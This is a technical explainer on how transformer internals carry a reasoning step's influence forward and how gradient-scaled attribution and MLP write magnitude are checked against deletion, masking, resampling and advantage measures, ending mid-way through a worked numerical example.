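# Gradient attribution and MLP write size as measures of how much a reasoning step influences later computation

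## How a reasoning step can affect what a model computes next

Many large language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Only some of the sentences in a trace change the answer when removed. Researchers can find out which sentences matter by intervening, which means changing a step, running the model again and looking at what changes. That takes many runs, so researchers are also interested in signals from inside the model that take less computation. One is gradient-scaled attribution, which multiplies an internal vector by the rate at which the answer changes as that vector changes. Another is write magnitude, the length of the vectors that the model's MLP layers add to its running state while it processes the step. Judging either signal requires knowing how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current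 language models, carries information from one sentence to the next.

### Tokens, traces and steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

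In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reasoning traces that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 48 layers, wrote for hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens a sentence. Bogdan and colleagues treat the sentence as the natural unit because a single token is seldom a coherent thought and a paragraph tends to combine several. Here, a reasoning step usually means a sentence.

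One of their problems, used here as a running example, is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so the model first works toward an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in four bits, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal. It reaches 419,430 in sentence 32, calculates that this takes 19 bits, finds that this conflicts with 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and in sentence 66 explains the difference by the leading zero. Sentences 13 and 32 somehow affect what the model computes dozens of sentences later.

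### Inside a layer

Models of this kind are decoder-only transformers: stacks of layers, with one vector per token position that travels up through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that vector the residual stream, and most later work on the insides of these models has kept the name. The stream at a position starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry. Each layer then makes two additions to it. An attention block reads the stream and adds its output. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) reads the updated stream and adds an output of its own, the MLP write. With h(ℓ, t) for the stream at position t after layer ℓ, a(ℓ, t) for the attention output and m(ℓ, t) for the MLP write:

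h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

No layer overwrites anything. Unroll the equation over all L layers and the final state is a plain sum:

h(L, t) = embedding of token t + a(1, t) + m(1, t) + … + a(L, t) + m(L, t)

Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier layers' output in this way.

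Before each block reads the stream, the model normalises a copy of it, a step the equation leaves out. The common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). With either method, doubling every entry of the stream leaves the normalised copy unchanged. The blocks therefore respond to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length, so a write of a given length has less effect when the stream is already long. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, uses an unembedding matrix to turn the result into a score for every vocabulary entry, and applies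 a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

Attention is the only operation in the stack that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. At position t, a head computes a query from the normalised stream at t and uses a key and a value from the stream at every position up to and including t. It takes the inner product of the query with each key, scales the results, and passes them through a softmax, which gives weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. Later positions do not affect the computation at earlier ones, so a token's keys and values never change once computed. In practice the model stores them and reuses them for each new token.

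The MLP has no such view of its surroundings. Leaving out bias terms, its write is

m(ℓ, t) = W_out · g( W_in · norm( h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) ) )

where W_in and W_out are learned matrices and g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of g's output is the activation of one neuron, and the write is the sum of the neurons' output vectors (the columns of W_out), each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Only position t appears on the right-hand side. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, draw the consequence for their own subject, the refusal of harmful requests: an MLP neuron cannot compare tokens, so it can only work on signals that are already in the stream at its position. Yet the MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Most of the machinery works on one position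 at a time.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions two variations on this design. In parallel blocks, as in Google's PaLM, the MLP reads the residual stream as it was before attention added to it. Mixture-of-experts layers send each token to a few MLPs out of many. In both designs, the MLPs still process each position separately.

### Two routes forward

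Go back to sentence 32, with its 419,430. Its influence on later computation can take an attention route or a text route.

Through attention, later positions retrieve information from the sentence. When the model starts to verify the decimal value in sentence 46, each new position forms queries, compares them with the keys stored at sentence 32, and takes in the values whose keys match. Bogdan and colleagues tested for such links by masking all attention from later tokens to one chosen sentence, in every layer and head, and measuring how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. Masking sentence 32 distinctly changed the predictions for sentence 46 and for sentence 59, where the model confirms the value. Masking sentence 12, where the model goes back to check its answer of 20 bits, affected predictions as far away as sentence 66. The sizes of these effects call for some caution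 because the model was never trained with a sentence masked out, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied attention heads in Llama-2 7B as it solved puzzles about fictional creatures ("Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus"). They found several heads, all in the 16th layer or later, that write the answer token into the residual stream at the same time. Some of these heads took the token from the model's generated reasoning, and others took it directly from the question or the worked examples in the prompt. So a step may state information that the model later uses, even though the model got that information from elsewhere. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, found that roughly 3% of heads specialise in retrieving facts and rules for individual reasoning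 steps. Disabling the circuits they identified dramatically reduced performance on deductive reasoning but only slightly reduced performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

In the text route, a step's tokens change the probabilities of the next token, the sampler picks one, and that token becomes input to everything after it. If the model had written something else in place of sentence 13, it might never have started the decimal conversion, and later positions would then have had no sentence 32 to attend to.

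The text route carries little information at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a sampled token carries less than 17 bits, while the residual stream at the same position holds thousands of numbers. But text can carry information to layers that attention cannot reach. Within a single run, what layer 30 computes can reach layer 31 at the same position or a later one, but never layer 5. A sampled token can bring some of that information to layer 5 because it re-enters at the bottom of the stack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with circuit theory. One run through a fixed number of layers has a fixed depth however long the input is, and the model can add depth only by producing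 a token and feeding it back in.

He and colleagues also measured how much models depend on the written trace. They trained small transformers to compute long products in finite groups, a task that requires step-by-step work for suitably chosen groups. The models solved products of every length tested when they had a written trace, but fell to chance when it was erased. Erasing the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reduced their accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME by between 0.52 and 0.82.

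These drops are large, but we can't use them to separate the two routes, because erasing a trace removes the stored keys and values along with the words. The benchmark figures also don't measure reasoning alone. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a trace, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that beginning already stated the answer, so part of the drop may come from removing a written answer that the model could have copied. Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace did not reduce accuracy, which fits the attention route, since an attention head can find a sentence anywhere in the trace once it has been written.

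### Where an MLP write can go

The MLP in layer ℓ adds the vector m(ℓ, t) to the stream at position t. MLPs in later layers may transform it there, but it can reach other positions only through an attention block in layer ℓ+1 or above, which turns the stream at t into keys and values. The attention block in layer ℓ can't carry it because that block runs before the MLP. In a 48-layer model, a write in layer 1 has 47 attention blocks above it, while a write in layer 47 has one.

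The last layer's MLP write (layer 48) at token t passes only through the final normalisation and the unembedding, where it changes the probabilities of token t+1. The keys and values that later positions look up at t are all computed before this write, so it can affect those positions only through which token is sampled as t+1. If the text is held fixed, the write has exactly zero effect on every prediction after the one for token t+1, however large the vector is. This follows from the architecture, without any experiment, and the same holds for the last layer's attention output.

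The computation at a token's position predicts the next token. The model therefore chose the final 0 of 419,430 at the position before it, not at the position that holds it. The MLP writes at a step's tokens both help choose the next token and leave information for later positions to attend to, and the size of a write does not distinguish between these effects. Because of the one-token offset, the writes at the last token of sentence 32 help choose the first token of sentence 33.

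### Gradients and the price of resampling

The gradient of a quantity with respect to an activation is the rate at which the quantity changes as the activation changes. Suppose the quantity is the log-probability of the answer 19, and the activation is one entry of the stream at some position in sentence 32. If raising the entry by 0.01 raises the log-probability by 0.005, the rate is 0.5. A vector has one such rate for each entry, and together these rates form its gradient. For a small change to the whole vector, the change in the quantity is close to the inner product of the gradient and the change to the vector. The gradient is the slope at the current activation, so it is reliable for larger changes only as far as that slope holds. Finding the rates one at a time would take a separate run for each entry. Backpropagation, which is also used to train these models, finds the gradient for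 every position and layer in one backward pass. It works from the output back through the network with the chain rule, reusing intermediate results. Each target quantity needs its own backward pass, so measuring how each of 144 sentences depends on the earlier ones takes a pass for each sentence.

Both measures take far less compute than resampling. Bogdan and colleagues estimated a sentence's importance from 100 continuations sampled at that point in the trace. A trace of average length would need more than 14,000 continuations, or some 30 million generated tokens if a typical continuation is half as long as the trace. Write magnitude needs no backward pass, only a run of the model on the text to record the lengths of the write vectors. Gradient-scaled attribution needs one run over the finished trace, which processes all positions in parallel, and one backward pass, which takes about twice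 as much compute as that run. It gives a score for each of the roughly 200,000 MLP writes in an average trace, while resampling gives one number per sentence.

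## What the signals are supposed to estimate, and how they are checked

Gradient-scaled attribution and write magnitude each give every step of a trace a score. These scores have to be checked against interventions, in which we change one step and measure how far a target quantity moves. The target is often the log-probability of the final answer, but it can also be the log-probability of a later step or the share of fresh continuations that end in a particular answer.

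Researchers have changed reasoning steps in five main ways. They delete the text, block attention to it, erase its activations, copy its activations into another run, or let the model write something else in its place. Each method gives "influence" a different precise meaning. In the formulas below, x is the question, c is the trace with steps s₁ to sₙ, a is the answer, and p(a | …) is the probability the model gives that answer.

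### Deleting a step or blocking attention to it

The simplest intervention cuts a sentence out of the trace and runs the model on what remains. The effect on the answer is

D(i) = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c without sᵢ)

A positive D(i) means the answer was more probable with the step than without it. D(i) is a fixed-text effect because every other sentence stays as the model first wrote it. If the model instead regenerates the rest of the trace after the change, the difference is the total effect, which includes the step's effect on the later text.

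Blocking attention keeps the sentence in the text but hides it from later tokens, whose attention weights on the rest of the text increase proportionally so that they still sum to one. When Bogdan and colleagues masked sentences in this way, the model's computation at later positions was nearly the same as if the sentences had been deleted. The main difference is that blocking doesn't shift later tokens to earlier positions, as deletion does.

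To measure the result, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) · log( P(k) / Q(k) ), summed over all outcomes k

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. Bogdan and colleagues computed it between the model's predictions with and without the block at every token of a later sentence, then averaged the logarithms of these values over the sentence.

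Removing one item at a time can understate the importance of items that carry the same information. In the running example, sentences 32 and 33 both state the number 419,430, so deleting either one leaves the number in the text. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) contrasts these leave-one-out scores with greedy pruning, which removes the token whose removal does the least damage, rescores the remaining tokens, and repeats. Once one copy of a number is gone, the other gets a high score.

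*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole steps. It counts a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without that step. The procedure removes steps one after another and restores a step if the shortened trace fails a test. The test appends a prompt for the final answer and samples five completions, at least four of which must be correct. This labels each step as important or not, without a graded score, and the labels can depend on the order of removal.

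### Erasing and transplanting activations

An experimenter can also leave the text alone and change the vectors that the model computed from it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, define two such measures for single tokens. With hᵢ for the residual-stream states at token i, they are

necessity(i) = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c, with hᵢ set to zero)

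sufficiency(i) = log p(a | x, with hᵢ patched in) − log p(a | x)

The necessity test runs the model on the full trace and removes one token's states. The sufficiency test runs the model on the question alone and replaces the state at the final position with the state from token i. Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching.

A token can easily be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. If five tokens all carry the answer, any one of them is sufficient, so none is necessary. If the answer depends on combining two numbers, each number may be necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. Zhao and colleagues found that ranking tokens by exact necessity and by exact sufficiency gives almost independent rankings.

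Some researchers report sufficiency as a recovery score, where 0 is the result with the activations zeroed and 1 is the result of the unaltered run. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies this score to internal features that a model uses both when predicting an answer and when processing its chain of thought. Patching in only those shared features gave an average recovery of 1.05, so the answer was sometimes more probable than in the unaltered run. The paper attributes this to the patch also leaving out features that interfere with the answer. A recovery near 1 therefore shows that the features can produce the answer, but not that the patched computation matches the original.

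### Letting the model write a different step

In resampling, the model itself supplies the alternative. Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations, or rollouts, from the point just after sentence Sᵢ, and another 100 from the point just before it, where the model writes some new sentence Tᵢ and carries on to an answer. That gives two distributions of final answers. If most of the new sentences mean the same as the old one, though, the two distributions will match however much the sentence matters. So they keep only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ:

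counterfactual importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

A is the final answer when the trace contains Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer when it contains Tᵢ. Two sentences count as different if a small sentence-embedding model gives them vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in the paper's data.

Sentence 13 of the running example, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal, had the highest counterfactual importance in its trace. In one replacement for this sentence, the model proposed trying the decimal conversion first and reached the right answer. In another, it began writing out the binary form of the first digit, with its leading zero, and reached a wrong answer. The filter is meant to discard replacements like the decimal one, which repeat the original step, and keep replacements like the binary one.

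Bogdan and colleagues sorted sentences into eight types. Sentences that state a plan, express uncertainty, or go back on an earlier claim had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. The same was true in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Calculations scored highest on an older measure, which forces the model to answer after each sentence and compares the forced answers from before and after the sentence. This measure misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion when it is forced to answer.

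The evidence comes from ten mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence has the most room to change the outcome. The measure becomes noisy when the model nearly always writes the same thing. If only five of the 100 rollouts contain a different sentence, the distribution of answers that follow a different sentence has to be estimated from those five.

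They also scored pairs of sentences by resampling, measuring how much more often something like sentence j turns up later if sentence i is in the trace. These scores correlated with those from blocked attention in 19 of the 20 traces, but weakly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, but some must come from the definitions, since blocking attention gives a fixed-text effect and resampling gives a total effect.

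### Advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, have two complaints about KL-based scores. The KL divergence has no sign, so a step that leads the model to its answer and a step that leads it away can score the same. It also rises when probability moves between two answers that nobody is asking about. They propose to use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

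A(s, step) = Q(s, step) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a chosen answer when it continues from the text s, and Q(s, step) is the same probability after the step is added. The chosen answer can be the correct one or, for self-advantage, the one the trace reached. Both probabilities were estimated from 50 rollouts per step. In one trace, a sentence that suggested an error in the problem set-up had no effect. A later, similar-looking sentence that located the error in the coordinates of one point raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

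A step can be logically indispensable and still score zero. Du and colleagues give the case of a model that evaluates a Boolean expression and gets it right from any point in its trace. The steps that work out the subexpressions are required, but the model was going to write them anyway, so none of them changes the expected outcome. They also derive what happens if we compare a step with its alternatives only, leaving out the rollouts in which the model writes the same step again:

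leave-one-out advantage = A(s, step) / (1 − π)

where π is the probability that the model writes this very step. Suppose it writes a correct subexpression 99% of the time and always succeeds afterwards, and writes a wrong one 1% of the time and always fails. Then V is 0.99, Q is 1, and the advantage is 0.01. The leave-one-out advantage is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, the largest value possible. When π reaches 1 there are no alternatives left, and the second measure has no value at all.

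Comparing two neighbouring points in a trace with 50 rollouts each can, in the worst case, reliably detect only probability changes of about 0.28 or more. Du and colleagues therefore pooled rollouts from neighbouring steps and looked for places where the probability jumps to a new level and stays there. They called a step consequential if the jump very probably exceeded 0.1. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps qualified.

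They then asked language models to pick out these steps from the text. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a ranking puts the few consequential steps ahead of the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts, so the researchers estimated a noise ceiling by scoring one half of the rollouts against the other. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored a ninth of that ceiling. Models fine-tuned for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers, where the ceiling was about 0.6. On traces with correct answers they reached only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. A reader's judgment of which step mattered is therefore a poor reference for checking an internal signal, at least when the reader is a language model.

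### A causal model of a single trace

Resampling asks what the model might have written. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, stay with the one trace that it did write and ask how each part depends on the earlier parts. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question into S units and the output into T units, which can be sentences, paragraphs or other segments. It then sets up a structural causal model, a set of equations that each express one variable in terms of its causes. For output unit t, the equation is

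mean log-probability of unit t = Σ αₛₜ · I(question unit s) + Σ βᵣₜ · I(output unit r) + γₜ + error

The second sum runs over the output units before t. Each I is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, and γ is a constant.

AttriCoT finds the coefficients by deleting each unit in turn, running the model on the remaining text, and fitting the equations by linear regression. A single run gives the log-probabilities of all later units, so S + T runs are enough to score every pair. A 144-sentence trace with a three-sentence question needs 147 forward passes and no text generation, while resampling needs over 14,000 continuations.

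When every run deletes exactly one unit, the regression has only as many distinct observations as coefficients, so it fits exactly. Each β is then just the drop in unit t's mean log-probability after unit r is deleted, which is the D(i) from above with a later step as its target. The regression adds something beyond these individual drops only when there are more runs. Wei and colleagues tried a version with twice as many runs, in which the extra runs each delete two units, and it improved results on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K by less than 1%.

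The AttriCoT paper tests its rankings with perturbation curves. For each output unit, the test removes up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the top-ranked, and records how far the output unit's log-probability falls. A larger area under the curve means a better ranking. The paper compares AttriCoT with language models prompted to rank the units and with variants of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method, which remove the same units but measure the effect by KL divergence. Among methods that make about the same number of model calls, AttriCoT came first in 19 of 20 combinations of four reasoning models and five datasets. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, where a KL variant led by less than the standard error. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's area was 3% to 19% larger than that of the better KL variant and far larger than that of any prompted model.

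Some of this lead follows from the choice of test. The curve measures how far the log-probability of the written text falls after deletions, and AttriCoT's scores measure the same kind of fall. The KL divergence also counts deletions that make the written text *more* probable, which reduce the fall the curve measures. The experiment therefore shows that single deletions predict joint deletions fairly well, but not that AttriCoT's scores would agree with resampling.

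Wei and colleagues also explored a method that uses the model's internals and takes less compute. After one full run, it sets the attention weights on a unit's tokens to zero in a single layer, recomputes that layer's attention output, and passes the result through the layer's MLP and then directly to the unembedding. On GSM8K, even with the best layer chosen for each model, it reached only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's area. The method leaves out how removing a step would change the keys and values of later steps, and how later layers would process the difference.

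### One trace, several rankings

A small invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. The question is how many posts a straight 30-metre fence needs if there is a post every 5 metres. The model writes:

1. "There is a post at both ends, so I need one more post than there are gaps."
2. "30 ÷ 5 = 6 gaps."
3. "6 + 1 = 7 posts."

Suppose that before step 1, the model answers 7 in half of its rollouts and 6 in the other half. Once it has written step 1, it always answers 7. Self-advantage is then 0.5 for step 1 and zero for the two calculations.

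Next, we delete one step at a time and keep the rest. With step 3 in place, the model can copy the 7, so deleting step 1 lowers the answer's probability only from 0.99 to 0.98, and deleting step 2 doesn't lower it. Without step 3, the model has to do the last addition without writing it out, and the probability falls to 0.90.

If we instead take the probability of step 3 as the target, step 2 matters most. Deleting step 1 lowers the probability that the model writes "6 + 1 = 7 posts" next from 0.90 to 0.45. Deleting step 2 lowers it to 0.09, because the model then usually does the division first.

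Finally, we can give the model one step alone and have it answer immediately. With no trace, it outputs 7 with probability 0.40. Step 1 alone raises this to 0.80, and step 3 alone raises it to 0.98. Step 2 alone leads toward the wrong answer, 6, and lowers the probability of 7 to 0.20.

| Measure | Step 1 (rule) | Step 2 (gaps) | Step 3 (posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advantage | **0.50** | 0 | 0 |
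| Deletion, effect on log-probability of the answer | 0.01 | 0 | **0.10** |
| Deletion, effect on log-probability of step 3 | 0.69 | **2.30** | – |
| Step alone, gain in log-probability of the answer | 0.69 | −0.69 | **0.90** |

Each step ranks first on at least one line of the table. A signal that ranks step 3 first would be correct for the effect of deletion on the answer but wrong for advantage. Saying that a signal "finds the important steps" therefore means little without specifying the measure and the target.

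### Inputs that the model never meets

One objection to masking is that the model was not trained on masked sentences. The same objection applies to deleting text and altering activations. The model's behavior under these changes may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

Deleting a reasoning step worsens the model's predictions partly by removing information and partly by leaving text that no longer makes sense. For example, if we cut the sentence in which the model works out 6 × 4,096 = 24,576, a later sentence adds 24,576 to a running total without any explanation of where it came from. Nikankin and colleagues guard against incoherent text with a score they call attainability, which is based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. A shortened trace scores 1 if its perplexity is no higher than the full trace's, and 0 if it is as high as when the correct answer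 is stated straight after the question. They required a score of at least 0.8. This threshold also stops the procedure from reducing a hard problem to the single sentence "The answer is 19", which would be sufficient but which the model would be very unlikely to write at that point.

If we ignore bias terms, a token whose state is set to zero has a key and a value of zero. Every query has an inner product of 0 with that key, and the softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight. The token therefore still takes attention from other tokens but adds nothing to the output, so zeroing a token is not the same as removing it. Zhao and colleagues warn that changing a token's states in all layers at once may compound the disturbance and substantially disrupt the computation, and in practice they work with one layer at a time. Replacing the state with an average, or with the state from another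 input, keeps it closer to values the model normally produces, but the result then depends on which replacement we pick.

Resampling mostly avoids the objection because the model wrote every word of the alternatives, so Bogdan and colleagues used it to validate their attention-blocking scores. The correlation of 0.20 is enough to show that the blocking scores aren't just an artefact of strange inputs, but it's too low to confirm the score of any particular pair of sentences. Resampling also measures something different, as the fence example shows, so it can't replace the other interventions. None of the fixed-text measures accounts for the possibility that the model would restate a removed step's content later.

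### Comparing a signal with a reference

With a model, a target and a reference measure fixed, the basic check is to score every step of a trace both ways and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation does this with one number. If there are n steps without ties, and d is the difference between a step's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. It should be calculated within each trace and then averaged over traces, because scores from different traces are on different scales. For the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Wei and colleagues found a mean absolute score of 0.21 on the short traces of GSM8K and 0.03 on the long traces of GPQA, a set of science questions. If we pooled all the steps, a signal could correlate well with the scores just because it differs between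 short and long traces.

A correlation over all steps gives every rank the same weight. If only one step in fifty has any real effect, as in Du and colleagues' data, most of the comparison is between noise and noise. It is then more useful to count how many of the signal's highest-ranked steps are also among the reference's highest-ranked. This overlap should be reported with its chance level, because two unrelated rankings will share about 30% of their top 30%. Noise in the reference also limits how well any signal can match it, and the split-half ceiling described above shows that limit.

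Another check skips the reference scores and intervenes directly on the steps that the signal selects, as a perturbation curve does. This check needs a comparison with random choices, because many traces contain a lot of text that the model can do without. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares its selections with random deletion at the same removal rate, to separate the quality of the ranking from the effect of having many unnecessary steps. When Nikankin and colleagues tried removing steps in random order, and kept only the removals that left the answer intact, 22% to 33% of the steps remained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose and ranked the steps, 31% to 43% remained. A reduction to 40% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the steps were chosen well.

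Activation patching also needs a control for vector length, because a long vector can disturb a run more than a short one regardless of what either encodes. A fair comparison therefore patches in other vectors of the same length. Zhao and colleagues report that their most sufficient tokens recovered far more of the answer signal than random tokens or norm-matched controls did. The same control can also separate gradient attribution from MLP write size. If the steps with the highest gradient-scaled attribution affect the answer no more than other steps with equally large MLP writes, the gradient adds no information about influence beyond write size.

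### Step length and position

Both signals score each token, or each layer at each token, and these scores have to be combined into one score for the step. Adding them up favours long steps. Write magnitude is the length of a vector, which can't be negative, so every extra token raises the total, even a comma. A 40-token sentence with writes of length 10 at each token gets 400, while an 8-token sentence with writes of length 20 gets 160. Gradient-scaled scores can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel and their sum grows more slowly. If they scatter at random around zero, the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a sentence four times as long typically has a total about twice as large in magnitude.

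Length affects the target in the same way. The log-probability of a later step is a sum over its tokens, so a long step will seem to depend more on everything before it. Wei and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens. But if a step's whole influence rests on one number in a 30-token sentence, the mean divides that number's score by 30. Long steps may also have more effect because they contain more information, and correcting for length would then remove part of what we want to measure. It makes sense to report both the sum and the mean, and to include the token count as a competing signal. If the count does as well as the write magnitude, there is no reason to record activations.

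A signal can also pick up a step's position by accident. Wei and colleagues found that one step's importance to another falls steeply over the first few steps between them, then levels off into a long tail. When they averaged each step's influence over all later steps, the average rose sharply near the end of the trace for most models and datasets. They attribute this to the averaging, because a late step has only a few successors, all nearby, while an early step's average includes a hundred distant ones. Attention-based scores have a similar problem. Bogdan and colleagues note that later sentences share attention with more predecessors, which lowers their scores, but are also closer on average to the sentences that follow, which raises their scores. They excluded the four nearest sentences from the average and acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

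A simple control is to rank the steps by their distance from the target and see how much of the reference this ranking explains. To find out what a signal adds, one can regress the ranks of the signal and of the reference on step length and position, then correlate the residuals. How much this correction matters depends on the reference. Nikankin and colleagues found that the importance they could read from a model's activations had little correlation with a step's position or length, so a signal that mostly tracked either would do badly on their measure. The same signal could look much better than it is if the reference were the effect of deleting a step on the next few steps.

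## Gradient-scaled attribution: definition, derivation and assumptions

Take one activation h from the model's run on a finished trace, such as the residual stream at one token after layer 20. Let F(h) be the target quantity as a function of that activation, with everything downstream recomputed as usual, and let ∇F(h) be its gradient. Researchers use this gradient to score the activation in three ways:

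gradient norm = ‖∇F(h)‖

gradient × activation = ∇F(h) · h

attribution patching = ∇F(h) · (h − h′)

In the last formula, h′ is the value of the same activation when the model reads a different text.

The gradient norm is the rate at which the target changes when h moves in the direction that changes the target fastest. It has no sign and does not depend on how far h would have to move for its information to disappear. The other two scores multiply the slope by a distance, either from h to zero or from h to h′, so they estimate a change in the target. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while attribution is measured in units of output. Its example is the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). When both inputs are zero, the slope is 1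 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine.

Sources name these scores inconsistently, so the name alone doesn't show which one a paper used. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the gradient "sensitivity" and uses "saliency" for gradient × input, while Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, uses "saliency" for the size of the gradient alone.

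### From input saliency to attribution patching

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) traces the use of the bare gradient to Baehrens and colleagues in 2010 and Simonyan and colleagues in 2014, who asked how a small change to an input affects a classifier's score. Denil and colleagues (2015) then multiplied the gradient by the input word's embedding. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, while the product describes what a feature contributes compared with a baseline, here zero.

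The same arithmetic works on activations inside a network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, credit the idea to Figurnov and colleagues (2016), Molchanov and colleagues (2017) and Neel Nanda, who developed it for language models while at Anthropic. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda wanted a faster substitute for activation patching, which needs a new run for every activation it tests. His method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. He estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommended using it to find candidates, then checking them with exact patching.

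### The estimate and its error

Setting h to zero changes the target by F(h) − F(0). Taylor's theorem expresses F(0) through the value, slope and curvature of F along the straight line from h to zero:

F(0) = F(h) − ∇F(h) · h + ½ hᵀ H(ξ) h

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F, and ξ is some point on the line. Rearranging gives

F(h) − F(0) = ∇F(h) · h − ½ hᵀ H(ξ) h

The left side is the exact effect of removal. The first term on the right is gradient × activation, and the last term is what it leaves out. If β is the greatest curvature in any direction at any point on the line (the largest operator norm of H), then

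|error| ≤ ½ β ‖h‖²

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) gives the first-order argument for input features. Zhao and colleagues give the same argument, with this remainder and bound, for the residual stream at a reasoning token, and use it to estimate their necessity measure at one layer. The derivation requires F to have continuous second derivatives near the line. β is unknown for a real trace without further computation, so the bound can't be used to certify a particular score. Under the bound, halving the activation's length cuts the worst-case error to a quarter if the curvature stays the same.

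Attribution patching replaces h with h − h′ throughout, so the bound becomes ½ β ‖h − h′‖². The estimate can therefore be good when the difference between two runs is small, even if both activations have large norms. Zhao and colleagues use this form for sufficiency, multiplying the gradient at the final position by the difference between the reasoning token's state and the state already there.

### A worked example

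Let the probability of an answer be sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and z = w · h, and let the target be its logarithm. With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.5, −0.25),

z = 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75

The answer's probability is 0.679 and its log-probability is −0.387. If we set h to zero, z becomes 0, the probability falls to 0.5 and the log-probability falls to −0.693. The true effect of removing h is therefore a drop of 0.306 in log-probability.

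The slope of log sigmoid(z) is 1 − sigmoid(z), which is 0.321 at z = 0.75. The gradient with respect to h is 0.321 × w = (0.160, −0.080). For attribution patching, suppose another run gives h′ = (2, 2), so z is 0.5 there.

| Score | Value | Change it estimates | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.179 | – | – |
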